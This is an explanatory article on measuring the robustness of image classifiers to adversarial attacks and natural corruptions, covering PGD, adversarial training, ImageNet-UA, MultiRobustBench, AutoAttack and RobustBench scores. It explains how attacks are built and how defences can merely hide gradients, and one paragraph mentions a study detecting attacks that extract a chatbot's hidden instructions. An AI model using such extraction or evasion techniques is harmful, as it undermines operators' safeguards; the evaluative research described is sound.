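# Universal robustness against unseen attacks and natural corruptions: what it means and how it is measured

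## What robustness to attacks and to corruptions means

Universal robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to keep giving correct answers when its inputs change in ways that its training did not cover. An attacker may make these changes, or they may come from fog, a shaking camera or a cheap sensor. Most of the research concerns image classifiers. A classifier can withstand the kind of attack it was trained on and still fail on another kind, or on an ordinary blurred photograph. Calling a classifier "robust" therefore means little without saying which changes the evaluator tried and how hard they searched for a harmful one.

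### Classifiers and adversarial examples

An image classifier is a function f that takes the pixel values of an image x and returns one label from a fixed list. Most of the evidence about image classifiers comes from two datasets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as frog and truck. The usual version of ImageNet has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Early papers also use MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. A classifier's clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that it labels correctly.

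Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that they could change the label a network gave to a photograph by making changes to its pixels that a person could hardly see. They got AlexNet, a leading ImageNet network of the time, to label a series of unrelated pictures "ostrich". They called the altered images adversarial examples, and made one for every image they tried, in every network they studied. Many of these images also fooled other networks, including some trained on different data. The definition has hardly changed since. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) describes an adversarial example as a natural-looking input, made by a small and well-crafted change to a real one, that the network mislabels, such as a picture of a panda that it no longer labels "Panda".

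In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used a linear model to explain why such a small change can matter. A linear model multiplies each of n input values by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose an attacker shifts every input by a tiny amount ε, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. Every shift then pushes the output the same way. If the average size of a weight is m, the output moves by ε·m·n, which can be large because n runs to thousands. Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough to linear for the same attack to work.

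### What an attacker may change

A "small" change needs a limit, or an attacker could replace the panda with a picture of a bus. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made the limit explicit by giving each image a perturbation set S, which contains all the changes the attacker may make. Researchers usually specify S by choosing a norm, which measures the size of a change, and a budget ε, which is the largest size allowed.

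Three norms account for most of the literature. The l_1 norm adds up the sizes of all the changes, the l_2 norm is the straight-line distance between the old image and the new, and the l_∞ norm is the largest change to any one value. "l_p" stands for any of them. For an image of only three pixels, they work out like this:

| Change to the three pixels | l_1 | l_2 | l_∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, −4, 0) | 7 | 5 | 4 |
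| (4, 4, 4) | 12 | 6.9 | 4 |
| (7, 0, 0) | 7 | 7 | 7 |

An l_∞ budget of 4 allows the change (4, 4, 4) but excludes (7, 0, 0), while an l_1 budget of 7 allows (7, 0, 0) but excludes (4, 4, 4). The choice of norm therefore determines whether a faint change everywhere or a strong change in a few places counts as small.

The same thing happens at full scale. Pixel values usually run from 0 to 1, and an ordinary 8-bit image divides that range into steps of 1/255. *RAMP* (Jiang and Singh, 2024), a method for training against several norms at once, uses the common CIFAR-10 budgets of 12 for l_1, 0.5 for l_2 and 8/255 for l_∞. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values. Changing all of them by 8/255 stays within the l_∞ budget, but the change has an l_1 size of about 96 and an l_2 size of about 1.7, both well over their limits. The l_1 budget lets an attacker change a dozen values from 0 to 1, which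 the l_∞ budget rules out. None of the three sets contains another, so a defence that covers only one of them leaves parts of the other two uncovered.

### How an attacker searches

Evaluators normally give the attacker white-box access, meaning full knowledge of the network's structure and weights. The attacker can then compute how the loss, a number that is high when the network's answer is badly wrong, changes with each pixel value. This gradient shows in which direction to change each pixel to raise the loss, and how fast the loss would rise. An attacker with only black-box access can submit images and see the network's answers, but cannot compute the gradient.

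Goodfellow and colleagues used the gradient once. Their fast gradient sign method moves every pixel value by ε in the direction that raises the loss, and on MNIST, with a generous ε of 0.25, this single step made one network mislabel 89.4% of the digits. Projected gradient descent (PGD), now the standard attack, takes many smaller steps. For an l_∞ budget it runs as follows:

1. Start at a random point within the budget around the original image.
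2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value.
3. Move each value a small distance α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Project the result back into the perturbation set, by resetting any value that has strayed more than ε from the original to the nearest permitted value. Then return to step 2, for a fixed number of rounds.

In symbols, one round is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\right),$$

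where θ stands for the network's weights, y for the correct label, L for the loss and Π for the projection. (The word "descent" is a leftover from optimisation theory; the attacker is climbing.) For other norms, as Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, lay out, the attacker keeps the same loop but steps in the steepest direction under the norm in question and projects onto the nearest point that the budget allows.

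PGD searches for the most harmful perturbation but can miss it. To check how much it misses, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The final losses clustered tightly, without outliers, and the researchers conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better. They conceded that isolated, more harmful points might still exist. Robust accuracy, the share of test images that a model still labels correctly after such a search, can therefore overstate the model's true robustness within the perturbation set but cannot understate it.

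### Training against the attack

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right].$$

The attacker solves the inner maximization by finding the perturbation δ in S that most increases the loss on a given image. The developer then looks for weights that keep the average loss over the data D low under these attacks, which is the outer minimization. To do this, the developer runs PGD against the current network on each batch of images, updates the weights on the attacked images, and repeats. Danskin's theorem justifies updating on the attacked images, because it shows that the gradient of a maximum equals the gradient at the point where the maximum occurs. Maini and colleagues point out that the theorem does not strictly apply, since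 PGD solves the inner problem only approximately, though the procedure works well in practice against the perturbations used in training.

Mądry and colleagues' networks stayed more than 89% accurate on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10 against the strongest attacks they tried. Searching for the worst perturbation during training, rather than just adding noise, is essential. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on their one-step attack, its error rate under that attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Networks they trained on random noise of the same maximum size still had error rates of 86.2% and 90.4%.

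If the inner loss in the min-max formula is low for every δ in S, no attack confined to S will succeed, but an attack that uses perturbations outside S still could.

### Random fog and optimised fog

A natural corruption is a degradation such as noise, blur, weather or compression that nobody optimised to cause errors. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built the standard benchmark of these, ImageNet-C. They defined corruption robustness as an average over a set C of corruptions, which they intended to approximate what a camera meets in the world:

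$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\left[P_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(c(x))=y\big)\right].$$

Corruption robustness is an average-case measure, while adversarial robustness is a worst-case one. For adversarial robustness, an image counts as correct only if the model still labels it correctly under the most harmful perturbation in the set.

Simulated fog illustrates the difference between corruptions and attacks because researchers have used it as both. Hendrycks and Dietterich generate a random fog pattern for each image with the diamond-square algorithm, a computer graphics technique that turns random numbers into cloud-like textures. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, kept the algorithm but let an attacker optimise its parameters. The image still looks like a foggy photograph, but the fog now lies where it most disrupts the particular network's prediction.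 Random versions of their new attacks, which also included snow and two other distortions, had little effect on classifiers, while the optimised versions produced confident errors. The optimised snowflakes were fainter than the random ones, so heavier snow does not explain the errors.

Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, who expanded the same paper in 2023, measured the gap for eight attacks, not including fog. A standard ResNet-50, a widely used ImageNet network, has a clean accuracy of 76.1%. Its accuracy averaged 55.2% with the eight distortions at random settings and 1.6% with optimised settings. Drawing more random samples does not close the gap. In another comparison, a random search with 1,000 tries per image left accuracy at 74.1%, while a gradient-based search reduced it to 7.2%.

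The linear explanation accounts for much of this. Random noise raises the output at some pixels and lowers it at others, and these effects cancel on average. On MNIST, Szegedy and colleagues found that accuracy was still 51% under noise so heavy that people could hardly read the digits, but adversarial changes roughly a sixteenth of that size reduced it to zero. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, derived bounds that run continuously from random to adversarial noise, depending on how sharply the boundary between two classes curves. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022) proposes an intermediate standard with a tolerance ρ, under which an image passes if at least a share 1 − ρ of random perturbations leave its label correct.

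Models need average-case tests as well as the usual worst-case test because the two cover different perturbations. The usual worst-case test covers a small l_p budget, while real fog alters most of the pixels in a photograph by far more than 8/255. If both tests covered the same perturbations, the average-case one would be redundant, since accuracy under the worst fog cannot exceed accuracy under typical fog. Average-case failures also remain common in recent models. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined six large models from OpenAI and Meta that convert images into numerical summaries for other software to use. They found that the models were generally not robust to nine kinds of everyday edit, including JPEG compression and brightness changes, and that the edits also reduced the accuracy of classifiers built on the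 summaries.

### Three claims under one word

Calling a model robust can mean any of three things. The narrowest is robustness to one attack family, for instance to every l_∞ perturbation of up to 8/255.

Multi-norm robustness is a broader claim. Here the perturbation set is a union of balls, a ball being everything within budget under one norm:

$$S = \{\delta : \|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon_p \text{ for at least one } p \in \{1, 2, \infty\}\}.$$

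The attacker may use whichever norm works on each image, and evaluators report union accuracy, the share of images that a model classifies correctly under every attack in the set. A model that is robust under one norm can still be vulnerable under another. In *Towards Universal Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training*, Jiang and Singh (2024) compared models by certified accuracy, the share of images for which a proof rules out any successful perturbation within the budget. A model trained for the l_∞ norm scored 5.4% under l_2, and a model trained for l_2 scored 0% under l_∞.

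The broadest claim is universal robustness, which covers unseen attacks (some authors write "unforeseen") and natural corruptions. For the narrower claims, which cover one norm or several, an evaluator can write down the whole perturbation set and a developer can train on it. A universal claim covers perturbations the developer did not train on, and an evaluator can only test a sample of them. Kaufmann and colleagues formalise this by imagining a population of attackers, each with a different perturbation set, and averaging the model's accuracy across them. Each attacker still searches for the worst case, and the developer may not train on any of the attacks in the test.

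### Where the term comes from

The word "universal" first had a narrower meaning in this literature. Mądry and colleagues titled a section of their 2017 paper "Towards Universally Robust Networks?", but they meant a guarantee against every attack within one perturbation set. In 2020, Maini and colleagues called robustness to multiple perturbations an essential step towards "the eventual objective of universal robustness", but they did not define that objective.

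Jiang and Singh's RAMP paper defines universal robustness as "generalization ability against a range of unseen adversaries and common corruptions". It measures average accuracy over five severity levels for corruptions and union accuracy for unseen attacks. RAMP training reached 75.5% on corruptions and 26.1% on unseen attacks. The first figure is average-case and the second is worst-case, so the term covers two quite different levels of performance. Their paper on certified training uses "universal certified robustness" more narrowly, to mean average certified accuracy over rotation, translation, scaling, shearing, contrast and brightness, which leaves out weather and sensor noise.

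"Universal robustness" is sometimes confused with the unrelated term "universal adversarial perturbation". *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) explains that the latter is a single perturbation that fools a network on most inputs. "Universal" there refers to the range of images on which one perturbation works, whereas in "universal robustness" it refers to the range of perturbations that a model withstands. That range depends on the model's training as much as on the attack, because fog that is unseen for one network may have been in another's training data.

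## Deciding which perturbations count as unseen

Before running any test, an evaluator writes down what the developer knew and used while building the model, because this decides which attacks count as unseen. The evaluator also has to check that the test perturbations leave the right answer unchanged, because otherwise the test could count a correct response as an error.

### The two sets an evaluator writes down

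Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023), in *MultiRobustBench*, a public leaderboard for CIFAR-10 classifiers, describe the evaluation as a game between an attacker and a learner, who builds the model. An attack P in this game is a function that takes an image x, its label y and a model h. Among all the altered images that a constraint C allows, it returns the one with the highest loss. The constraint is part of the definition, so l_2 perturbations of up to 0.5 and l_2 perturbations of up to 1 are two different attacks. The game has three steps:

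1. The environment fixes K, the set of attacks that can occur at test time, and K_learner, the set of attacks that the learner knows about. It also fixes a threshold γ.
2. The learner trains and selects a model, using the training data and information about the attacks in K_learner only.
3. The learner wins if the model's error over K is at most γ times the lowest error that any available model could reach.

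If the best possible model would still get 40% of images wrong, a γ of 1.25 lets the learner win with an error of up to 50%. Because the learner is compared with the best possible model, it does not lose for failing against attacks that no model could withstand.

The relation between K and K_learner gives three settings:

| Setting | Relation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Full knowledge | K and K_learner are the same | The developer trains on l_1, l_2 and l_∞ attacks, and the evaluator tests on the same three |
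| Partial knowledge | The sets overlap but differ | The attacker may make any change that leaves a person's answer the same, and the developer can model only the l_p part of that |
| No knowledge | The sets have nothing in common | The developer prepares for faint l_p changes, and the attacker covers part of the image with a conspicuous patch |

Dai and colleagues consider partial knowledge the most realistic setting for image classifiers, because an attacker can use the known attacks as well as new ones.

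The same defence can fall under no knowledge or partial knowledge depending on which attacks the evaluator puts in K, so a reader needs to see both K and K_learner, not just the name of the setting. Perceptual adversarial training, one of the defences on the leaderboard, trains on perturbations that stay small under a distance computed from a neural network's internal features. Its inventors tested it on l_p attacks, recolouring and small spatial warps, and Dai and colleagues class it as partial knowledge because it did not train on those. By their own definition, though, it is a case of no knowledge if K holds only the new attacks, because K then has no overlap with K_learner. It becomes partial knowledge once the evaluator adds the training attack to K.

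The leaderboard also lists the share of test attacks that count as seen for each model. It uses nine attack types at 20 strengths each, plus the unattacked images, for 181 conditions in total. For a model trained on l_2 perturbations of up to 0.5, five conditions (2.8%) count as seen: the unattacked images and the l_2 attack at 0.125, 0.25, 0.375 and 0.5.

### Error over many attacks

"Error over K" can mean several things, and Dai and colleagues give three definitions. The expected error weights each attack by how often the attacker uses it. The maximum error is the error under the single most damaging attack. The third option keeps one error value per attack and sets a separate threshold for each:

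$$\mathbb{E}_{P\sim\mathcal{P}(K)}\,\mathrm{err}(h;P),\qquad \max_{P\in K}\mathrm{err}(h;P),\qquad \big[\mathrm{err}(h;P)\big]_{P\in K}.$$

Suppose three attacks fool a model on 20%, 30% and 70% of images. If the attacker uses them equally often, the expected error is 40%, but evaluators rarely know how often real attackers would use each method. The maximum error is 70%, and the third definition keeps all three error rates. Union accuracy differs from all of these measures because the attacker picks the best attack for each image. If the second attack fools exactly the 30% of images that the third doesn't, union accuracy is zero.

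### Rules for the defender

ImageNet-UA, the benchmark that Kang and colleagues built around their optimised fog and snow, puts the idea of a knowledge set into practice with two rules. One is that the developer must let the attacker compute gradients through the model. Some defences only hide the gradient, for instance by making it zero almost everywhere. PGD then has no direction to follow and misses harmful perturbations that a different search would find. MultiRobustBench similarly accepts only models that have nonzero gradients, give the same output each time for a given input and run no optimisation while classifying.

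The other rule is that a defence must not use the test attacks. It began as advice in 2019, when Kang and colleagues discouraged adversarial training on the benchmark's six attacks (l_1, Elastic, JPEG, Fog, Snow and Gabor) and encouraged developers to train on others. Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues made it a requirement in the 2023 version, which scores models on eight core attacks and sets aside eleven more that developers may use to tune their settings.

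Fog was one of the six test attacks in 2019 and is one of the eleven tuning attacks in the 2023 version. A developer who trained on fog would go against the 2019 advice but comply with the 2023 rule. A report should therefore name both the benchmark and its version.

The rules deliberately favor the attacker. Kaufmann and colleagues tried many step sizes for each attack to make it as strong as possible, but a developer may not adjust anything in response to those attacks. After a model is released, attackers can often study it and invent new attacks that its developer could not have studied.

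### Larger budgets and new search methods

Strictly speaking, an l_2 perturbation of size 0.51 is unseen for a model trained on sizes up to 0.50. Dai and colleagues give this as an example of a mismatch between K and K_learner, but they expect such a small difference to reduce accuracy only slightly. They count smaller budgets of a known attack as known, which is reasonable because the larger ball contains the smaller one. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues, 2025) goes further and includes larger budgets among the new attacks that a model must adapt to, for instance l_∞ at 12/255 after training at 8/255. A larger budget is a fair test, but it measures how quickly a defence weakens beyond its training range. A report should describe it that way and keep "unseen attack" for a different type of change.

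Sometimes an unseen attack is new only in its search method. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) trains a detector to flag attacked images, using examples from PGD and a one-step gradient attack. It then tests the detector on images from four other attacks and reports robustness to "unseen attack families". This test is meaningful for a detector because each search method may leave its own traces in the image. For a classifier, a new algorithm that searches the same l_p ball can produce only perturbations that training was already meant to cover. If it succeeds where PGD failed, PGD was too weak, and the evaluator should lower the robust accuracy for the original perturbation set.

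*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) uses a cleaner split. It tests a detector on four families of attacks that try to make a chatbot reveal its hidden instructions. In each round, the researchers excluded one family from training and validation and used it only for testing. The detector caught 99.98% of the held-out attacks on average. This figure may be so high partly because the four families have much in common, and leaving out one family at a time cannot rule that out.

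### Training data that resembles the test

Developers often train on altered copies of their images, a practice called data augmentation. Researchers usually exclude the exact corruptions they test on from these augmentations. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, found that this is not enough to make a corruption unseen. They trained CIFAR-10 models on various augmentations other than motion blur, then tested them on motion-blurred images. Geometric changes such as shifts greatly improved performance over training on clean images, while colour changes did not improve it. The training method overlaid several altered copies of each image, and overlaid shifted copies look like a blur.

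To measure such resemblance, Mintun and colleagues passed images through a trained classifier and recorded how far each alteration moved the network's internal features on average. They then took the distance between a corruption and the closest of 100,000 sampled augmentations:

$$d=\min_{a\in A}\big\|f(a)-\mathbb{E}_{c}[f(c)]\big\|,$$

where f is the average movement, A the sample of augmentations and c a random instance of the corruption. They computed this for 512 augmentation schemes and the 15 corruptions of CIFAR-10-C, the small-image counterpart of ImageNet-C. For 12 of the 15, a smaller distance went with a lower error, with a rank correlation above 0.6. Brightness was an exception.

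The minimum in the formula matters because a few similar training images are enough to lower error on a corruption. When Mintun and colleagues mixed impulse noise (scattered bright and dark pixels) into the training data, error on that noise stayed low unless its share of the data was almost zero. An evaluator who checks only the names of the augmentations, or only what made up most of the training data, can easily miss the overlap between training and test corruptions. The problem is worse for models trained on billions of web images, many of which are already blurred or compressed.

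### Tuning and model selection

A developer can also fit a model to the test attacks without training on them. Suppose someone trains 20 models on l_∞ attacks alone, measures all of them under adversarial snow and publishes the best. No snow entered the training data, but some of the published model's score on snow is luck that would not carry over to another attack. Dai and colleagues cover this case by defining the knowledge set in terms of the information that guides model selection. Developers can tune on the eleven spare attacks in ImageNet-UA instead.

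Selecting a model by its test score is legitimate when the goal is to estimate the best possible accuracy against an attack. Dai and colleagues estimated this for each attack by training models directly on it and keeping the version with the highest robust accuracy on the test set. Doing so would invalidate a claim about unseen attacks, but they used these models only as reference points.

### When the attack becomes public

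In 2019 Kang and colleagues defined an unforeseen attack as one "unknown to the defense designer". Taken literally, this means the attacks in their own benchmark are not unforeseen for a designer who has read the paper. The 2023 rule requires only that the designer not use the test attacks. An evaluator can check this, at least if the developer publishes the training code. It is much harder to establish that the designer didn't know about an attack, and designers usually do know about the attacks in a public benchmark.

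As a benchmark ages, its corruptions are more likely to have influenced which training methods researchers use, even if no model trains on them. *Generalist++* (2025) calls all the corruptions in CIFAR-10-C "unseen" for the models it compares. That can be true of their training data, but CIFAR-10-C had been public for six years, during which researchers kept the methods that scored well on it and dropped others. When Mintun and colleagues built new corruptions that looked unlike the standard ones, augmentation methods designed for robustness did markedly worse on them, although some still beat ordinary training.

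Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues handle publication by putting a date on the knowledge set. If T(P) is the time when the defender discovers attack P, then

$$K(t)=\{P \mid T(P)\le t\}.$$

The defender must keep the loss low on everything in K(t), but a higher loss is acceptable during a grace period after each discovery. This fits the practice of updating models after release. *Position* (2024) calls for defences that developers can update quickly, and criticises robustness research for treating the model as fixed once it is in use. In a one-off evaluation, "unseen" has to be defined relative to a date, and results on a new attack that the evaluator has not published are stronger evidence than results on a well-known one.

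### Why the true label must survive

No model can be robust to every perturbation. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) points out that an attacker with a large enough budget can replace a picture of bananas with one of a crocodile, and a model that still answered "banana" would be wrong. If the attacker can turn any image into any other, a classifier that gives more than one answer has a robust accuracy of zero, because the attacker can always substitute an image that gets an answer other than the original label. The best strategy is then to give every image the same answer, which scores 10% on CIFAR-10.

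The perturbation set must exclude changes that alter the correct answer. An l_p budget does this only roughly, because perturbations of the same size can differ in whether they alter it. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple using an l_2 change of 19, and showed random noise of the same size beside it.

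They also attacked MNIST models by looking for small changes that made people read a different digit while the model kept its old answer. One model provably classified 87% of test digits correctly and kept those answers under any l_∞ change of up to 0.4. On images that the researchers altered by hand within that limit, it agreed with people only 12% of the time. The proof was sound, but the perturbation set included images whose true label had changed, so keeping the original answer, as the proof guaranteed, made the model wrong on those images.

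A better distance measure would help, but Tramèr and colleagues proved that a perfect one is as hard to build as a perfect classifier, so in practice evaluators have to ask people. A perfect measure would place every image closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another. Anyone who had it could classify images without error by storing one labelled example per class and giving each new image the label of the nearest example.

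### Checking labels with people

*The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015) reports an early check in which 349 online workers could read the great majority of the original and attacked MNIST digits they were shown. For the 2023 version of ImageNet-UA, Kaufmann and colleagues had four people label each image from a list that included "too corrupted", and took the majority vote. People were right on 95.4% of clean images and 91.2% of attacked ones. They did worse on Glitch, an attack that greys the image and shifts its colours in horizontal bars, getting only 80.2% right and marking 16% as corrupted or ambiguous. A model's failures on Glitch are therefore weaker evidence against it than its failures on Gabor noise, where people scored 93.4%. The study used the medium distortion level, so it does not show that the labels are still valid at the high level.

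Even within the standard CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, an attack can change an image so much that its label no longer fits. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a model that reached 73.71% robust accuracy, then had three people and GPT-4 label the 2,629 attacked test images that fooled it. They counted an image as valid if two of the four labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. 727 images failed this test, and some of them clearly showed a different class. Excluding those 727 images raises the model's robust accuracy to 79.49%. The exact count is uncertain because all three people were members of the research team. It is also specific to this model, since an attack on another model would produce different images.

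*SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) treats keeping the label and looking unaltered as separate conditions. People must give the altered image the same label as the original, and their average rating of how modified it looks must stay within a tolerance Δ of the rating for real images. The researchers tested six attacks that change colours or use image generators, and none met the second condition. Only the first condition is essential for universal robustness, because drivers expect a car to recognise a lorry even through visible fog.

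Their study is still a good model for how to question people. It had 346 participants, a number based on an advance calculation of how many ratings the statistical analysis would require. It screened out people with colour blindness, checked that the rest understood the task, and described the task without hinting at the expected answer. A label check needs the same care, plus a set of clean images for comparison, because people mislabel those too.

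### Four invented reports

Ana trains a classifier on l_1, l_2 and l_∞ attacks and reports a union accuracy of 45% against the same three attacks at the same budgets. This is a full-knowledge evaluation because she trained on every attack she tested. She can claim multi-norm robustness at those budgets, but she can't claim robustness to unseen attacks from this result.

Ben trains a model on l_∞ attacks of up to 8/255. He reports 52% accuracy under a new search algorithm at 8/255 and 31% under PGD at 12/255, and calls both attacks unseen. The first result checks his original robustness figure, and the second shows how the defence weakens at a larger budget. Both are still l_∞ attacks, so he can claim robustness only to that family, with some information about the limits of that robustness.

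Chloe trains with overlaid, shifted copies of each image, saves 12 versions of the model and publishes the one that does best on CIFAR-10-C. She reports 88% accuracy on "unseen corruptions". But she used all 15 of the benchmark's corruptions to choose the version, which puts them in the knowledge set, and her augmentations also resemble one of them, motion blur. She can claim 88% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C after tuning on it, but to claim anything about unseen corruptions, she would have to test the same version, unchanged, on corruptions that resemble neither the benchmark's nor her augmentations.

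Dev trains on l_2 attacks, tunes on adversarial fog and blur, and then runs the eight core ImageNet-UA attacks once, at the medium level. His model averages 14%, which he can report as its score on attacks he neither trained nor tuned on, at budgets where people still recognise most of the images. He has not tested any natural corruptions, so he cannot yet claim universal robustness in Jiang and Singh's sense.

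## Measuring robustness to one family of attacks

An evaluator first fixes a single perturbation set, such as all l_∞ changes of up to 8/255, and then has to find out how many test images the model still classifies correctly under every change in the set. Published figures have often been too high, in one case by 45 percentage points, because the attacks used to measure them were too weak.

### What an attack can establish

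The robust accuracy of a classifier f on n test images is

$$R(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i+\delta)=y_i\ \text{ for all }\ \delta\in S\big].$$

Nobody can compute this by trying every δ in S. At a budget of 8/255, each of the 3,072 colour values in an 8-bit CIFAR-10 image has up to 17 options, which gives about 10^3780 candidates per image. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) note in *RobustBench*, the paper behind the main public leaderboard for robust classifiers, that computing the exact figure for an l_p budget is NP-hard even for single-layer networks. An efficient general method is therefore unlikely to exist.

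An attack can miss a harmful perturbation, so the share of images that survive it is only an upper bound on R(f). Running further attacks on the same images can lower this bound but not raise it.

The RobustBench user guide, as reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, gives an example in which a classifier correctly labels 46 of 50 unaltered images. An ordinary PGD attack leaves 29 correct (58%). A PGD variant that adjusts its own step size leaves 27, and another variant with a different loss fools one more, leaving 26 (52%). The classifier's true robust accuracy on these images is therefore at most 52%.

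On the full test set, the same classifier scores 59.53% under a stronger attack. This is consistent with the 50-image result, because the bound applies only to the images the evaluator tested and a sample of 50 has a standard error of about seven points. With all 10,000 test images, the standard error is about half a point.

### The four parts of AutoAttack

AutoAttack, which Croce and Matthias Hein published in 2020, is the usual standard for l_∞ and l_2 evaluations. It runs four attacks in sequence, with no settings to tune. Each attack runs only on the images that the model still classifies correctly after the earlier attacks, so an image counts as robust only if all four fail on it.

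AutoAttack starts with APGD-CE, a version of PGD that tries to maximize the cross-entropy loss, which developers normally use in training. With a fixed step size, PGD can overshoot if the steps are too large or barely move if they are too small. APGD starts with large steps, halves them when progress stalls, and resumes from the best point so far. It therefore fools the model on images that an evaluator running PGD with a badly chosen step size would have counted as robust.

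The cross-entropy loss has a weakness of its own. It depends on the probability that the network assigns to the correct label, and if that probability is so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to exactly 1, the gradient is zero. A developer could cause this by multiplying all of a network's output scores by 1,000, which changes none of its answers and makes it no more robust. The next attack, APGD-DLR, replaces the loss with a ratio of differences between scores:

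$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y)=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\neq y}z_i}{z_{\pi_1}-z_{\pi_3}}.$$

Here z_y is the score of the correct label, and π_1 and π_3 are the labels with the highest and third-highest scores. If the correct label scores 8 and the other two score 5 and 2, the loss is −(8 − 5)/(8 − 2) = −0.5. Multiplying every score by 1,000 leaves the loss at −0.5, so the attack can still find a direction when the model is overconfident. The attack has succeeded once the loss is above zero.

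FAB, the third attack, looks for the smallest perturbation that makes the network score a chosen wrong label above the correct one, rather than trying to increase a loss. It treats the network as roughly linear near the current image and steps to the nearest point where the two labels would tie. It repeats this for several wrong labels and succeeds if any perturbation is within the budget. FAB can therefore find an error in a direction that the two APGD attacks did not take, for example when the loss rises fastest towards one label but the boundary with another is closer.

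Unlike these three attacks, Square Attack does not need useful gradients. It changes random square patches of the image and keeps each change that makes the network's scores worse. On an ordinary network this is less efficient than following the gradient, but it still works when the gradient is zero or misleading.

### RobustBench and its leading scores

RobustBench applies AutoAttack to other researchers' models. For CIFAR-10, it has leaderboards for l_∞ changes of up to 8/255 and l_2 changes of up to 0.5. It also has l_∞ leaderboards for CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, with the same limit of 8/255, and for ImageNet, with a limit of 4/255. Separate leaderboards cover natural corruptions. RobustBench's maintainers run the evaluations themselves. An entry appears as unverified unless its developer describes the method in a public paper and shares the model's weights.

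Like MultiRobustBench, the benchmark excludes models that have zero gradients, give random outputs or run an optimisation while classifying, so its top score is the highest only among the kinds of model it accepts. Croce and colleagues argue that the excluded defences often just make gradient-based attacks harder, and that each needs an attack built for it by hand. They say they will relax the restrictions if someone finds a reliable standard test for such defences.

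These are the leading scores:

| Dataset | Budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | l_∞, 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10 | l_2, 0.5 | 95.54% | 84.97% |
| CIFAR-100 | l_∞, 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet | l_∞, 4/255 | 78.62% | 59.68% |

The CIFAR-10 l_∞ score is from the RobustBench leaderboard as of April 2026, and the CIFAR-100 score is from RobustBench's CIFAR-100 leaderboard. The l_2 and ImageNet scores are from RobustBench's collection of downloadable models, which omits some leaderboard entries. Ecosyste.ms lists the l_2 score, and the software repository PyPI lists the ImageNet score.

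Progress on the CIFAR-10 l_∞ leaderboard has been steady but slow. The entry for Mądry and colleagues' 2017 method stands at 44.04%, about two points below the figure they reported. In 2021, the best score was 66.56%. Wang, Pang and colleagues reached 70.69% by adding 50 million synthetic images to the training data (*Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, 2023). They also trained the model with the leading l_2 score. Bartoldson and colleagues trained the current l_∞ leader in 2024, using 300 million synthetic images.

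Higher scores exist outside the leaderboard. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reported 74.97% for l_∞ and 86.06% for l_2 under AutoAttack. Its vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and relates them to one another, was not on the l_∞ leaderboard in April 2026. Much of the model's lead came from longer training. It was trained for 10,000 passes through the data, while a smaller version trained for 2,000 passes scored 71.31% for l_∞.

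The leaderboard has two columns for robust accuracy. One gives the AutoAttack result, and the other gives the lowest accuracy from any evaluation, including attacks by outside researchers. The second is the better estimate, because every attack gives an upper bound on robust accuracy and the lowest bound is the tightest.

### From one budget to a whole curve

Robust accuracy at 8/255 gives no indication of what happens at 6/255 or 10/255. A minimum-norm attack avoids choosing a budget in advance. For each image it searches for the smallest perturbation that causes an error and records its size, d(x). The share of images that survive at any budget ε then follows directly:

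$$\rho(\varepsilon)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[d(x_i)>\varepsilon\big].$$

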